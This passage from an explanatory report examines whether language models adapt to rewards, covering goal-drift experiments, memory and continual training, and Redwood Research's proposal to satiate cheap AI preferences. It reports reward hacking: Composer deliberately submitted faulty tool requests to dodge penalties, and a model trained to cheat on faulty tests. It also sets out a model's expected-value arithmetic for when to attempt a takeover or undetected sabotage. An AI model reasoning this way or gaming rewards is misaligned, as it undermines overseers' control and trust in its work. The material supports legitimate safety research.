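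A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety describes this as addiction-like behaviour, and Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, writes of "human-like levels of addiction". According to the paper, as quoted in *Deconstruct*, something like addiction requires that the model strongly prefer euphorics to every alternative and that exposure increase its desire for more. The door game supports the first condition for these images but doesn't establish the second.

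Williams writes that models converged on the euphoric door over multiple turns. Learning alone would produce this. After four rounds, the model has seen only one image from each door. Each door leads to a pool of images, so the model may need several more tries to identify the best one reliably. Language models also tend to continue patterns in their context, so a model that has chosen door 3 ten times is more likely to choose it again, whatever is behind it.

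The response could even be weakening without the totals showing it. The table shows three invented histories, in each of which a model chooses the euphoric door 82 times in 100 rounds.

| Invented history | Rounds 1–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns, then stays the same | 16 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 82 |
| Wants the images more and more | 14 | 19 | 24 | 25 | 82 |
| Learns, then tires of the images | 19 | 24 | 21 | 18 | 82 |

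Round-by-round figures would help identify the third history, but a slow learner could still produce the second history. A model that was tired of the images might also keep choosing them, because doing so carried no penalty and the other doors offered nothing better. The model that chose other doors in 39% of rounds may have been bored, curious or inconsistent.

The door game therefore shows that these models could learn which option led to what they preferred, but not whether they came to want it more. Williams, the guide and the Center's own summaries do not mention any test of whether the response to euphorics weakened with exposure. Offering models euphoric images also made them slightly more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse, which suggests that the images attract them somewhat, but not that the attraction grows.

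### Do the preferences belong to the model?

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, believes that models have no preferences of their own. The way models are trained gives this view some support, because companies reward them for answers that people find helpful and emotionally appropriate. According to Gioino, Ren's team accepts that a model trained to sound distressed or grateful may simply be good at giving those responses.

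A preference that comes from training can still affect what a system does. The argument about contented AI depends only on this effect and on the preference being stable enough to predict what the system will do once it has what it wants.

Williams's criticism concerns valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. He reviewed Ren and colleagues' paper and two others, and found that models have internal states that vary systematically with what happens in a conversation. This evidence would also fit a preference, a judgement that something is valuable, or a role the model is playing. He concludes that existing studies neither establish functional valence in language models nor rule it out. This is a more serious problem for claims about liking than for claims about wanting, because a model could choose one thing over another without finding either pleasant.

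Role-play is a problem for both. Williams discusses Anthropic research that found Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions the same way whether they belong to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. If a model's contentment belongs to a character, it may disappear when the model switches to another character. Role-play could also make a model seem to adapt when it hasn't. Training text is full of people who get bored with repetition, so a model might act bored on its fiftieth image even if it wants the images as much as before.

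Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tried to separate internal states from the accompanying words. They had models write about two "zones" with meaningless names. As each model processed the text again, they added a pattern of internal activity associated with good or bad feelings during the passages about one zone. They then removed the pattern and asked the model to choose a zone. The text was the same in every condition, so only the model's hidden record of processing it could differ. In five of seven models, the more positive the added pattern, the more the model favoured that zone.

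This is better evidence that something inside the model influences its choices than a self-report would be. But the pattern had about the same effect when the passages described another person's visit, and it affected the model's predictions of what a third person would choose just as much. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model treats the good or bad quality as a property of the zone, not as a memory of how it felt there. The effect was almost absent after only the initial training on text, and emerged mainly during a later stage that trained the model to favour some answers over others.

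They also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, tools to change its own internal activity. It regularly removed a negative pattern they had imposed, more often when the pattern was stronger, but did not tend to add a positive one. This resembles an agent that acts to relieve a need but otherwise does nothing, and it counts against the idea that language models in general crave good internal states. However, the result comes from a single model, and the Qwen models in the door game were choosing images, not changes to their own activity.

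### How much depends on the question

The preferences a model reports can also depend on how researchers ask about them. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight, in five question formats. Only five models gave complete enough answers for the main analysis. Of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% depended on the format and 12.4% held across formats. In simulated data with no format effect, the format-dependent share averaged 27.8%.

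Very similar formats produced similar rankings. When models chose between two outcomes and when they predicted which they would choose, the average rankings correlated at 0.99. But the correlation was −0.29 between forced choices and a format in which models could collect points by accepting a penalty described in words. Hung had to write some of the wording for that last format and can't entirely rule out that an error in it caused the negative correlation.

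The result matters for the command that ends conversations because leaving a distressing interaction was one of four outcomes for which Hung found no consistent differences between models across the five formats. Those formats did not include Ren and colleagues' questions about experiences, although one came from earlier work by members of the same team. The 87.6% also describes differences between models, not the share of each model's preferences that the question creates.

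In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) found more agreement between what models said and what they did. They asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, then let each one explore four virtual rooms containing letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. In some sessions the favourite room cost the most to enter, and in others it paid the least.

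The models' stated preferences correlated reliably with their behaviour, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. Their answers to a wellbeing questionnaire were less dependable, and generally changed when the researchers added irrelevant instructions, such as ending each sentence with a random mathematical symbol. Tagliabue and Dung remain uncertain whether their methods measure welfare.

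These rooms would be a good place to look for satiation. Sessions lasted 10 or 20 minutes, the model could leave a room whenever it liked, and its context included its recent actions. If its visits to its favourite room became shorter while other rooms stayed just as attractive, that would show declining interest without anyone asking how it felt. If it paid more and more to get back in, it might be wanting the room more.

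### A test for adaptation

Researchers could test for adaptation by giving a model the same preferred experience many times and measuring its choices along the way. Ordinary experiences would be enough, without euphorics. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they might repeat creative work (1.32) and use formatting data (0.50) as the fixed comparison option.

Before doing any creative work, the model would rate creative work and formatting from 1 to 7. It would then choose between them several times, with a different number of points added to formatting each time. If it chose creative work over formatting plus 9 points, but not over formatting plus 11, it would value creative work about 10 points more than formatting. The researchers would measure the ratings and this difference again after 5, 20 and 50 rounds of creative work. The points would have to be useful to the model, for example by letting it get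 something else it preferred, and the formatting task would have to stay exactly the same.

Some sessions would begin with a full description and several samples of both options. In others, the model would have to find out what the options were like. If the model's price rose only in sessions without this introduction, it was probably learning about the options. Changing the options' labels every round would stop the model from repeating an earlier answer. To check for role-play, the researchers could present the same history as another assistant's and ask the model to predict what that assistant would choose. If the predictions changed in the same way as the model's own choices, the model might be following a familiar story about boredom or craving.

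A separate group of sessions would contain the same number of neutral tasks, because a long context can affect a model's answers by itself.

**Adding a rest period.** The rest would have to be a stretch of unrelated work in the same session, with the earlier experiences still in the context. Leaving the model alone for an hour would do nothing, since a model with fixed weights doesn't change between turns. The table lists the expected results for each kind of change, once the controls have excluded learning and role-play.

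| Change | Rating of preferred experience | Rating of comparison option | Price of preferred experience | Price after rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| The feeling fades | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
| The model has had enough | Falls | Same | Falls | Stays low |
| The desire is met but returns | Falls | Same | Falls | Recovers |
| The standard rises | Falls | Falls | Same or higher | Same or higher |
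| The appetite grows | Same or lower | Same | Rises | Stays high or rises further |

If a model's standard has risen, it should rate the comparison option, formatting data, lower than before even though the task hasn't changed. Brickman's lottery winners similarly reported less pleasure than the controls in ordinary things like breakfast. Measuring what the model would give up to get more of the experience it prefers helps distinguish a change in that willingness from a fading feeling, which may be harmless.

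Testing a model before and after exposure with the same question format would avoid much of the problem Hung found. But exposure might change only how the model answers that kind of question, so the researchers should repeat the test in at least two very different formats, such as a direct choice and Tagliabue and Dung's rooms. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) similarly proposes checking whether several measures agree and whether a state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. Here, the researchers could give the model an unrelated job and see whether it neglected the job to get more creative work.

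Finally, they should start a new session with the same model and measure again how much it would give up for the experience. That amount should return to its original level unless a memory or a weight update has carried the change over.

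## What memory and continued training add to a language model

The record of past treatment that a language model needs in order to adapt can be in its context, in a stored memory or in its weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort AI systems by which of these can change. They write the system's internal state, which includes all three, as z, and the chance of a particular answer to an input x as

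p(answer | z, x).

In a frozen system z never changes, so the same input has the same chance of producing each answer, whatever happened yesterday.

| Arrangement | What could shift | What would undo the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, fresh context | Nothing between sessions | No reset needed |
| Fixed weights, long context | Expectations and stated goals within a session | A new session |
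| Stored memories | Expectations and stated goals across sessions | Deleting or correcting the memories |
| Weights updated in use | Dispositions, meaning tendencies that remain even when the context is empty | Restoring the earlier weights |

### Fixed weights and a fresh context

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a model in a chat does not change its weights. A model that starts every chat afresh therefore can't become more ambitious through use, but restarting also can't make it more contented than it was at release.

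Developers replace models, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that outsiders know little about how often. A researcher who measured a model's preferences in March and again in June could mistake a new version for the old one with changed preferences.

### A long context

During a long session, the context can change how a model judges a reward. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) adapted a task that psychologists use with people. Suppose one pair of slot machines pays 10 and 20 on average, and another pays 30 and 40. Someone who learned about each pair separately may later choose the machine that pays 20 over the one that pays 30, because the 20 was the better machine in its pair. The language models showed similar biases. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*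 (2024) points out that relative judgements can help a learner choose within a pair but mislead it when the options appear in new combinations.

This resembles an adaptation level, since a payment of 30 looks worse beside one of 40. But the standard comes from the two options being compared, so it doesn't have to rise as the model wins more, and it would not carry over to a new session.

Most research on long contexts has studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, goals that required different stocks. Each model then received news articles and stakeholder emails in favour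 of the other goal, but no order to change.

The drift score measures how much less of its budget a model puts into the right stocks under pressure than when left alone, so a fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, models told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Models therefore drifted further away from profit than towards it, which is some evidence against a general pull towards making money. Arike and colleagues caution that the messages given to the two groups may not have been equally persuasive. Telling a model that this was its one and only goal greatly reduced drift in both groups.

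Another of their tests comes closer to measuring whether an agent can stop accumulating. The model had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set value, then return to cutting emissions. The researchers were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an agent begins to treat a means, such as money, as an end.

All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64. The models were more likely to keep polluting stocks they already held than to buy new ones. This looks like habit, as when people keep earning after they have enough. It gives little reason to think the models had come to value money more.

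To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single word fragment repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction could not explain much of it. When they replaced the model's own replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of replies replaced. They conclude that models increasingly copy the pattern of behaviour in their context, though they call this particular evidence only suggestive. Copying could also help keep an agent contented. If its context held many occasions on which it had stopped after getting enough, it might be more likely to stop again.

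Newer models drift much less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test over 30 steps, and every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. But when the newer models took over a fund after GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests.

Menon and colleagues also had models pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the original instruction to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, but a version of Sonnet that reasoned at length before acting was much better at switching. A developer who lowered an agent's target mid-session might have the same problem, because the context would still contain a long record of the agent pursuing the higher target.

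### Is drift a form of adaptation?

Adaptation should depend on what a model has experienced, and usually on how much of it. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a change that seems to depend on neither in *ContextEcho*. They collected 57 long sessions of real work, mostly programming, and copied them at various points. They asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the session.

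A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat, then name Python as its favourite programming language after a long session. Ding and colleagues rated answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to an assistant's usual manner. After one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after meaningless text of the same length.

The change often appeared by the earliest measurement instead of building up gradually. Shuffled text from real sessions and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the models were probably responding to the general style of a working session rather than getting used to anything that had happened in it. Stating a preference for Python is also very different from wanting more of something.

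The result complicates the idea of a reset. Coding agents regularly summarize the older parts of a session to save space, but this did not reliably restore the model's usual manner. One short exchange reminding the model how to behave restored it in nearly all the models tested, though other inserted text may have much the same effect.

Drift can also bring out values that a model already has. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in random order and an instruction that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued for the other value. When the instruction favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was disobeying in all ten runs. It drifted very little when the instruction favoured security. The other two models mostly obeyed in both cases,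 although one, Claude Haiku 4.5, drifted towards security in a separate case where the instruction favoured convenience.

If training has given a model an appetite for more, a developer's instruction to act contented might lose its effect over a long task. The model's target would seem to rise, though the appetite had been there from the start. The comparison Saebo and colleagues used could help distinguish a rising target from an existing appetite. Researchers could ask some agents to be content with little and others to gather as much as possible, put equal pressure on both groups, and see which instruction the agents stop following.

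### Stored memories

An agent can remember a reward without valuing it less. A stored note that reads "received 10 credits" would only record a payment, while one that reads "10 credits is the least I should accept" would set a target for later sessions.

An agent's record of a preference can accidentally become a target. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising, which loses a little detail each time, can change the strength of a recorded preference. For example, "was satisfied with 10 credits but would have liked 12" could become "wanted 12 credits" and then "needs 12 credits". The agent's target would have risen even though no session had left it dissatisfied.

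*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* shows attitudes passing from one session to the next through notes. The researchers told agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro that they were workers on a team summarising technical documents. Half had their work accepted quickly, while a manager rejected the other half's adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. Over 3,680 sessions, the agents whose work was repeatedly rejected expressed slightly less faith in the system they worked under, a shift of about 2–5% on the survey's scale.

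In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote a note for a future instance of themselves. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the work. One Gemini agent advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents then read the notes and did only the easy version of the job. On average, those who read notes from agents that had done the repetitive job still expressed more critical attitudes. Without the note, a new session would presumably not have shown the effect.

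These agents had carried forward a bad experience, whereas hedonic adaptation concerns good ones. A closer test would have some agents write notes after unusually generous treatment and see whether their successors found ordinary treatment disappointing. The experiment measured what agents said in a survey, and the researchers left it to later work to test whether such agents work less or sabotage their tasks.

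Agents can also rewrite their descriptions of themselves. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) placed 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent had a fixed profile of its values, moral rules, personality and goals, and a copy that it could edit. It reviewed the editable copy whenever it had stored enough important memories. In runs of 40 rounds, five agents changed their profiles when the threshold for a review was low, two when it was higher and one when it was highest.

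In longer runs the agents added 111 moral rules, 27 of which warned against self-deception. One read "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy". Ng and colleagues stress that an edited profile does not show that the model has gained a lasting value or changed its behaviour. Each agent also saw both profiles in its instructions and was asked whether it had changed, which may have suggested that it should have.

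There is better evidence that memory can change what agents do. In one test in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), models sometimes behaved unsafely when they could consult records of past successes and failures, but none did without a memory. Some agents also relied on simple shortcuts that had previously been associated with high scores. An agent with such a memory might keep collecting resources because collecting had worked before, even if it valued each new unit no more than the last.

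### Weights updated in use

When training changes a model's weights, clearing its context and memories does not undo the change. Developers have to notice the problem and then restore an earlier version. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) argues that agents which refine their strategies through live use can become less aligned after release, so tests of the model as released may miss the problem.

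Training can also change traits that nobody meant to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that mentioned goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "nerdy" conversational style. In the experiment described earlier, training models to be cautious with money strengthened their preference for immediate rewards.

As of late 2026, most deployed language models still store their experience as text rather than in their weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that learning within a session and stored memories are already widely used, while weight changes after release are a subject of research. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (October 2026) tests another approach, storing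 patterns and adding them to a frozen model's internal activity.

The coding company Cursor comes closer to continual learning with its model Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company gathers billions of words and word fragments from users' sessions, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then checks the new version for faults and can release it about five hours after the cycle began. With an earlier model, Tab, which suggests edits as people type, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step.

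Composer is a single model trained on the reactions of all its users, so one pleasant session has little influence on it. But a reward that most users give could change it for everyone.

In some of the cases reported so far, a model learned to do less. Composer learned to make deliberately faulty tool requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples and the model avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and would have made far fewer edits if Cursor had not changed the reward. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Continued training evidently doesn't always make a system more acquisitive, since a model can learn to do less when that is better rewarded.

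A less obvious risk is that users' standards tend to rise. Composer's developers count dissatisfied replies, so if users were delighted with a certain quality of edit this year and complained about the same quality next year, the model would get less reward for the same work. Training would then push it to do better because its users had adapted.

### A treadmill in the training arithmetic

Many developers train language models by having them attempt the same task several times and comparing the results. In a common version, called group relative policy optimisation, each attempt gets an advantage:

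advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, four attempts give the following results.

| Scores | Group average | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
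| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | +1 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

As the model improves, the same score of 1 yields a smaller advantage, which eventually falls to zero. This looks like a hedonic treadmill, as do the shrinking prediction errors in simpler agents.

But the advantage is part of the update rule, not an experience or a payment that the model receives. When all four attempts succeed, the comparison leaves the successful behaviour in place, whereas a dissatisfied agent would try something else. The average also comes only from attempts at the same task in the same round, so a model that has solved a thousand easy tasks still gets an advantage of +1 for a success on a hard one if half its attempts at it fail.

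The way developers score the attempts matters more. Suppose the task is to earn at least 100 credits, and four attempts earn 100, 100, 100 and 110. If the score is the number of credits, the last attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, although all four completed the task. If the last attempt had earned only 100.1, it would have the same advantage, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Training would keep favouring whichever attempt collected most, however small the difference. If the score stops rising at 100, all four advantages are zero. So relative scoring can reward a model for always taking more, but only if the underlying score has no limit.

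### Harder tasks and human examples

A task that the model always solves teaches it nothing under this method, so developers have a reason to replace it with a harder one. Suppose a model must earn 100 credits to succeed at first, then 200, then 400. It could learn to earn whatever the task requires or to earn as much as possible. Both habits would succeed throughout training, and the difference would appear only if someone later gave the model a modest target and the chance to keep earning after reaching it.

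In ordinary training, each attempt starts with a fresh context, so the model has no record of its previous reward. Training might lead it to aim high, but it would have difficulty learning to aim higher than before. An agent that kept its memory between training tasks could learn to do this, because its past results would be in its context and beating them would earn more reward. This is still a conjecture, but as a precaution, developers could mix easy and hard targets in random order, state each target clearly, and give no credit for exceeding it.

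A language model might also learn from human writing to want more, since people in it who get a promotion often start thinking about the next one. Training a model to predict such stories could lead it to act one out when its own situation looks similar. The agents in the overwork experiment may have been playing the part of frustrated workers, as the researchers accept.

Human writing also includes people who retire early, give their money away or are happy with little. In the overwork experiment, some agents learned that their pay was unequal, sometimes because of a coin toss, and this made no big difference to their attitudes. Many people would resent losing pay on a coin toss, so the experiment suggests that models don't copy every human grievance and gives little support to the idea that they simply inherit human envy.

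A restless role that comes from the context should end with the session, but continued training could make it permanent. Ambitious employees may get more done, so a developer who rewards results could end up rewarding sessions in which the model acted like an ambitious employee. Each update would make that role a little more likely in every later session, even if the model had previously been satisfied with what it was given.

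## A proposal to keep AI systems satisfied, and how adaptation could undo it

An AI system that already has what it wants may not work hard. Its developers could train it to try harder, but the same training might leave it wanting more. Alex Mallen raises this problem in his own proposal, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published on 10 March 2026. Satiating an agent means giving it enough of what it wants that the want stops driving its choices.

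### Wants that cost little to meet

Mallen compares wants that are easy to satisfy to hunger. Evolution gave people a strong desire for food that has nothing to do with morality, but hungry people can still be good. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that nobody has to. Developers could likewise make sure that an AI system never has to deceive them to get something they could easily have given it.

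Hunger can also make an animal more obedient. A hungry dog works for treats as long as the trainer controls the food, but it is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when it has found a spilled bag of biscuits. Mallen thinks AI systems that do safety research will often resemble the unseen dog, because people can't check the research well enough to reward only good work.

His main candidate for a cheap want is a desire for reward. Training that rewards high scores may produce a system that cares about scores and cheats to get them, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers can give out high scores freely. If the system wants each score to go into a training update, they can compute the update and never release the resulting weights. Doing this for every output would raise the cost of running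 the system by about 70%. The want would be expensive to satisfy if the system cared about influencing the weights that do the company's most important work. A desire to disable monitoring would not count as cheap.

Mallen illustrates the benefit with Alex, an AI system in a story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Alex hides flaws in its work to get higher scores. Its developers punish the cheating they notice, which teaches it to cheat more carefully, and it eventually seizes control to secure its rewards. In Mallen's version, the developers discover that Alex would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any option with more than a 1% chance of a reward of 0. They promise it a reward of 1 after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. Rebelling would then risk the promised reward for little gain.

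### Finding a payment that is enough

To find a sufficient payment, developers start with a task typical of the system's real work. They choose a neutral outcome, such as no payment, for cases in which they catch the system misbehaving. Then they offer it a choice between

- a payment S for certain, perhaps with a bonus for good work, and
- a gamble with a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome.

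Developers adjust S until the system is roughly indifferent between S and the gamble. If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the system and the best cheap outcome is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.99, so S is worth about 0.99 too. Developers choose this number, the satisfied fraction U, in advance. A lower U gives the system more reason to work for a bonus but less reason to cooperate.

The developers repeat the test on other tasks, because a system may want different things in return for coding and for conversation. They also recheck the system from time to time. After release, they give it S whenever they don't catch it undermining their control. Mallen recommends the policy only if it doesn't make the system much less useful or more ambitious.

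Some systems might prefer the gamble however large S is. For these, Mallen suggests turning the payment itself into a lottery, with

chance of the largest payment = U + (1 − U) × task score,

where the task score runs from 0 to 1. With U = 0.99, a system that scored 0.5 would have a 99.5% chance of the largest payment. It would get nothing if the developers caught it trying to escape their control.

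The test works best when the system wants something developers can give separately for each task, such as a score, which they can vary each time. If a system wants its weights stored permanently, developers will either store them or not, so they can't honestly try out several rewards. They would have to rely on the system's answers to hypothetical questions, and Hung's study found that such answers can depend heavily on the format of the question.

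A system may also be unwilling to admit what it wants. Mallen twice offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for a good answer, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. Both times it denied having preferences of the kind he described. It refused to choose one time and chose the donation the other. That choice is very weak evidence of what it wanted, because Mallen had accidentally worded that version so that the donation could not be worse than the gamble. The denials are hard to interpret, since a system that wanted reward might deny it if it expected its developers to disapprove.

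### When a satisfied system would still rebel

As in the first section, let p be the system's own estimate of its chance of taking control, and q its trust, the probability it puts on the developers continuing to pay. A fully satisfied system holds back as long as p is less than q. If the payment is worth only U, cooperating is worth U × q on average, and the system holds back as long as

p < U × q.

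With U = 0.99 and q = 0.95, the AI holds back unless it thinks its chance of success is above 94%. Satisfaction can't make up for a lack of trust, because the two are multiplied.

The rule assumes that a takeover would give the system nothing it values more than the best reward that is easy to provide. If the system has more ambitious goals and values a takeover twice as much as that reward, the threshold halves to 47%. Mallen considers a system in which 90% of the wants are easy to satisfy and 10% are ambitious. Once the easy wants are satisfied, the system acts on the ambitious ones, though the risk of losing its reward still influences it.

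If the easily satisfied wants account for 0.9 of the value of a takeover and the ambitious ones for 0.1, cooperating is worth 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.85, so the system would still refuse an open rebellion with an 80% chance of success. But if it could sabotage some research with no risk of discovery, it would risk none of what it gets for cooperating, so its choice would depend on its ambitious wants. Mallen thinks satiation would probably be a bad idea for this system, but it might be a very good idea for one whose other 10% was a sincere wish to help.

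A system may also be too confident. The payment test uses odds that the developers state, so it doesn't measure how well the system judges its own abilities. Mallen notes that current systems often attempt problems too ambitious for them. A system that believed its rebellion had a 96% chance of success, when the real chance was 30%, would rebel and probably fail, but the attempt could still do a lot of damage.

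An AI system may distrust its developers' offers because developers control almost everything it sees. It can't easily check that they kept their promises in the past, and it may expect them to stop once they no longer need its cooperation. Forethought recommends that companies give their systems what they promised during training as well as after release, reserve a communication channel for genuine offers, and put their commitments in public records that would be hard to fake.

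### Training a satisfied system to try harder

The drive that makes a system cheat may also make it persistent. Mallen imagines a system whose code has just failed its tests for the tenth time. Its desire for reward would have made it try again, but with the reward guaranteed, it may prefer to save effort and stop. Training may also have balanced several drives against one another, so that satisfying one upsets the balance. Some people who read drafts of the proposal couldn't see why a satisfied system would be less useful, while others were almost certain that the proposal would fail for this reason.

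In theory, a small bonus should be enough to motivate a system. One that cared only about reward, and had no other use for its effort, would work as hard as it could for the last 0.01 of reward. Forethought also thinks developers could train a system to work equally hard whether it already holds $10 or $1,000.

Mallen expects that a little training would restore most of the lost effort. He worries that the training might do this by making the system care more about what it doesn't yet have. He calls this "hedonic adaptation", and it could leave the system unsatisfied by anything that is easy to give it, or much less concerned about losing what it was given.

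Suppose the system values its guaranteed payment at s and everything it could still gain at b. Then U = s/(s + b). The table shows how changes in s and b affect the rule when trust stays at 0.95.

| Change caused by training | s | b | U | Chance of success above which it rebels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Further gains matter twice as much | 99 | 2 | 0.98 | 93% |
| Further gains matter 66 times as much | 99 | 66 | 0.60 | 57% |
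| Further gains matter 396 times as much | 99 | 396 | 0.20 | 19% |
| The payment matters 66 times less | 1.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 57% |

A slight increase in ambition hardly matters, since the system starts with so little left to gain. Mallen considers a larger change. In his example, the loss from getting caught starts out 50 times as large as the gain from taking over, which corresponds to a U of about 0.98. To work hard, the system may have to focus mainly on the possible gain, and it may then no longer treat the loss as 50 times more important.

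Even a tiny bonus can create strong pressure in training, because the group comparison described in the previous section magnifies small differences in score. If developers guaranteed a score of 0.99 and made the last 0.01 depend on the quality of the work, attempts that scored 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 1 would produce the same advantages as attempts that scored 0, 0, 0 and 1. The system might respond by learning better working habits without valuing the bonus more, in which case U would not change.

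This process differs from the way people get used to a pay rise because the payment doesn't cause the change. The same training could make a system more ambitious even if nobody had ever paid it, and a system with fixed weights could receive payments for years without adapting in this way. Mallen's "hedonic adaptation" is closer to a rise in what the system aims for than to a decline in how it feels about what it has, because it concerns what the system will risk to get more.

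Mallen suggests that if satiation makes a system much lazier, its desire for reward probably doesn't direct its behaviour well enough for it to organise a takeover. The systems most in need of retraining might then be the ones whose desire for reward was least dangerous. But retraining could strengthen that desire, so developers would have to measure it again afterwards.

### A first experiment with a built-in want

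Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) proposes giving an AI system, in advance, a harmless desire to score well on its current task. If flawed training then rewards cheating, the aim is for it to strengthen this desire instead of a desire for power, much as a dam's spillway carries away excess water before it can damage the dam. After release, developers would tell the system that its score was already at the maximum, to satisfy this desire. The paper acknowledges that a system might associate the skills it learned in training with chasing a score, and be unable to use them fully once it was satisfied.

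Researchers reported a first test in May 2026, in *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”*. They first trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI system with a hunger-like desire for high scores, and gave it 200 examples of PRISM-4 deciding to cheat while unsatisfied. They then trained it on programming problems that each had one faulty test, so that only a cheating program could earn the reward.

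During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model's instructions described it as unsatisfied. When new instructions described it as satisfied, it cheated on only about 10% of new problems. A version that had not seen the 200 examples cheated about 100% of the time, even when described as satisfied.

Satisfaction may not explain the drop to 10%. A commenter on the experiment suggested that the model may have learned to cheat under one set of instructions and failed to carry the habit over to another. Changing the instructions was not enough on its own to stop the cheating, since the version without the examples kept cheating. But the examples could have taught the model to associate cheating with the word "unsatisfied" without giving it any desire that the developers could satisfy.

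The researchers also never trained the model while it was satisfied, so they couldn't have seen the adaptation Mallen describes. They list such training as a next step, to see whether it would restore any lost effort. If they repeated the original test afterwards and cheating had risen from 10% towards 100%, that would mean the promise of a maximum score had stopped working.

### One goal that is never satisfied

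Some systems might be impossible to satisfy from the start, because just one of their goals is insatiable or because they can never be certain that a goal has been met. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote If Anyone Builds It, give the example of a superintelligence that wants only to paint one particular car red. After painting it, the system could still spend more energy making sure that the car was red, and build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. This objection doesn't depend on the system's desires changing over time, so preventing adaptation would not answer it.

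However, doubt alone gives a system little reason to risk a takeover. Suppose the superintelligence is 99.9% sure that the car is red and will stay red. Complete certainty would add only 0.001 to a utility of 0.999. If it would lose the car in a failed takeover, it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.9%. A weaker system would rarely have such a chance, but a superintelligence that could take control at no risk would have a reason to do so, even to gain only the last 0.001.

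Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a fully satisfied superintelligence to be dangerous. One that needed only a few solar systems would probably start by taking the Earth's resources. It might also see people as a threat, because they could build a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the way people endanger chimpanzees, mostly without malice, to get land and wood.

Mallen largely agrees about systems this powerful. He proposes satiation as a temporary measure, mainly for systems that can't yet overpower their developers and mostly want to help, but do sloppy safety research because they also want high scores. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), also by Mallen, similarly argues that many systems that want reward or something like it would take modest or trivial resources to satisfy, but that wildly superhuman ones would pose an enormous risk.

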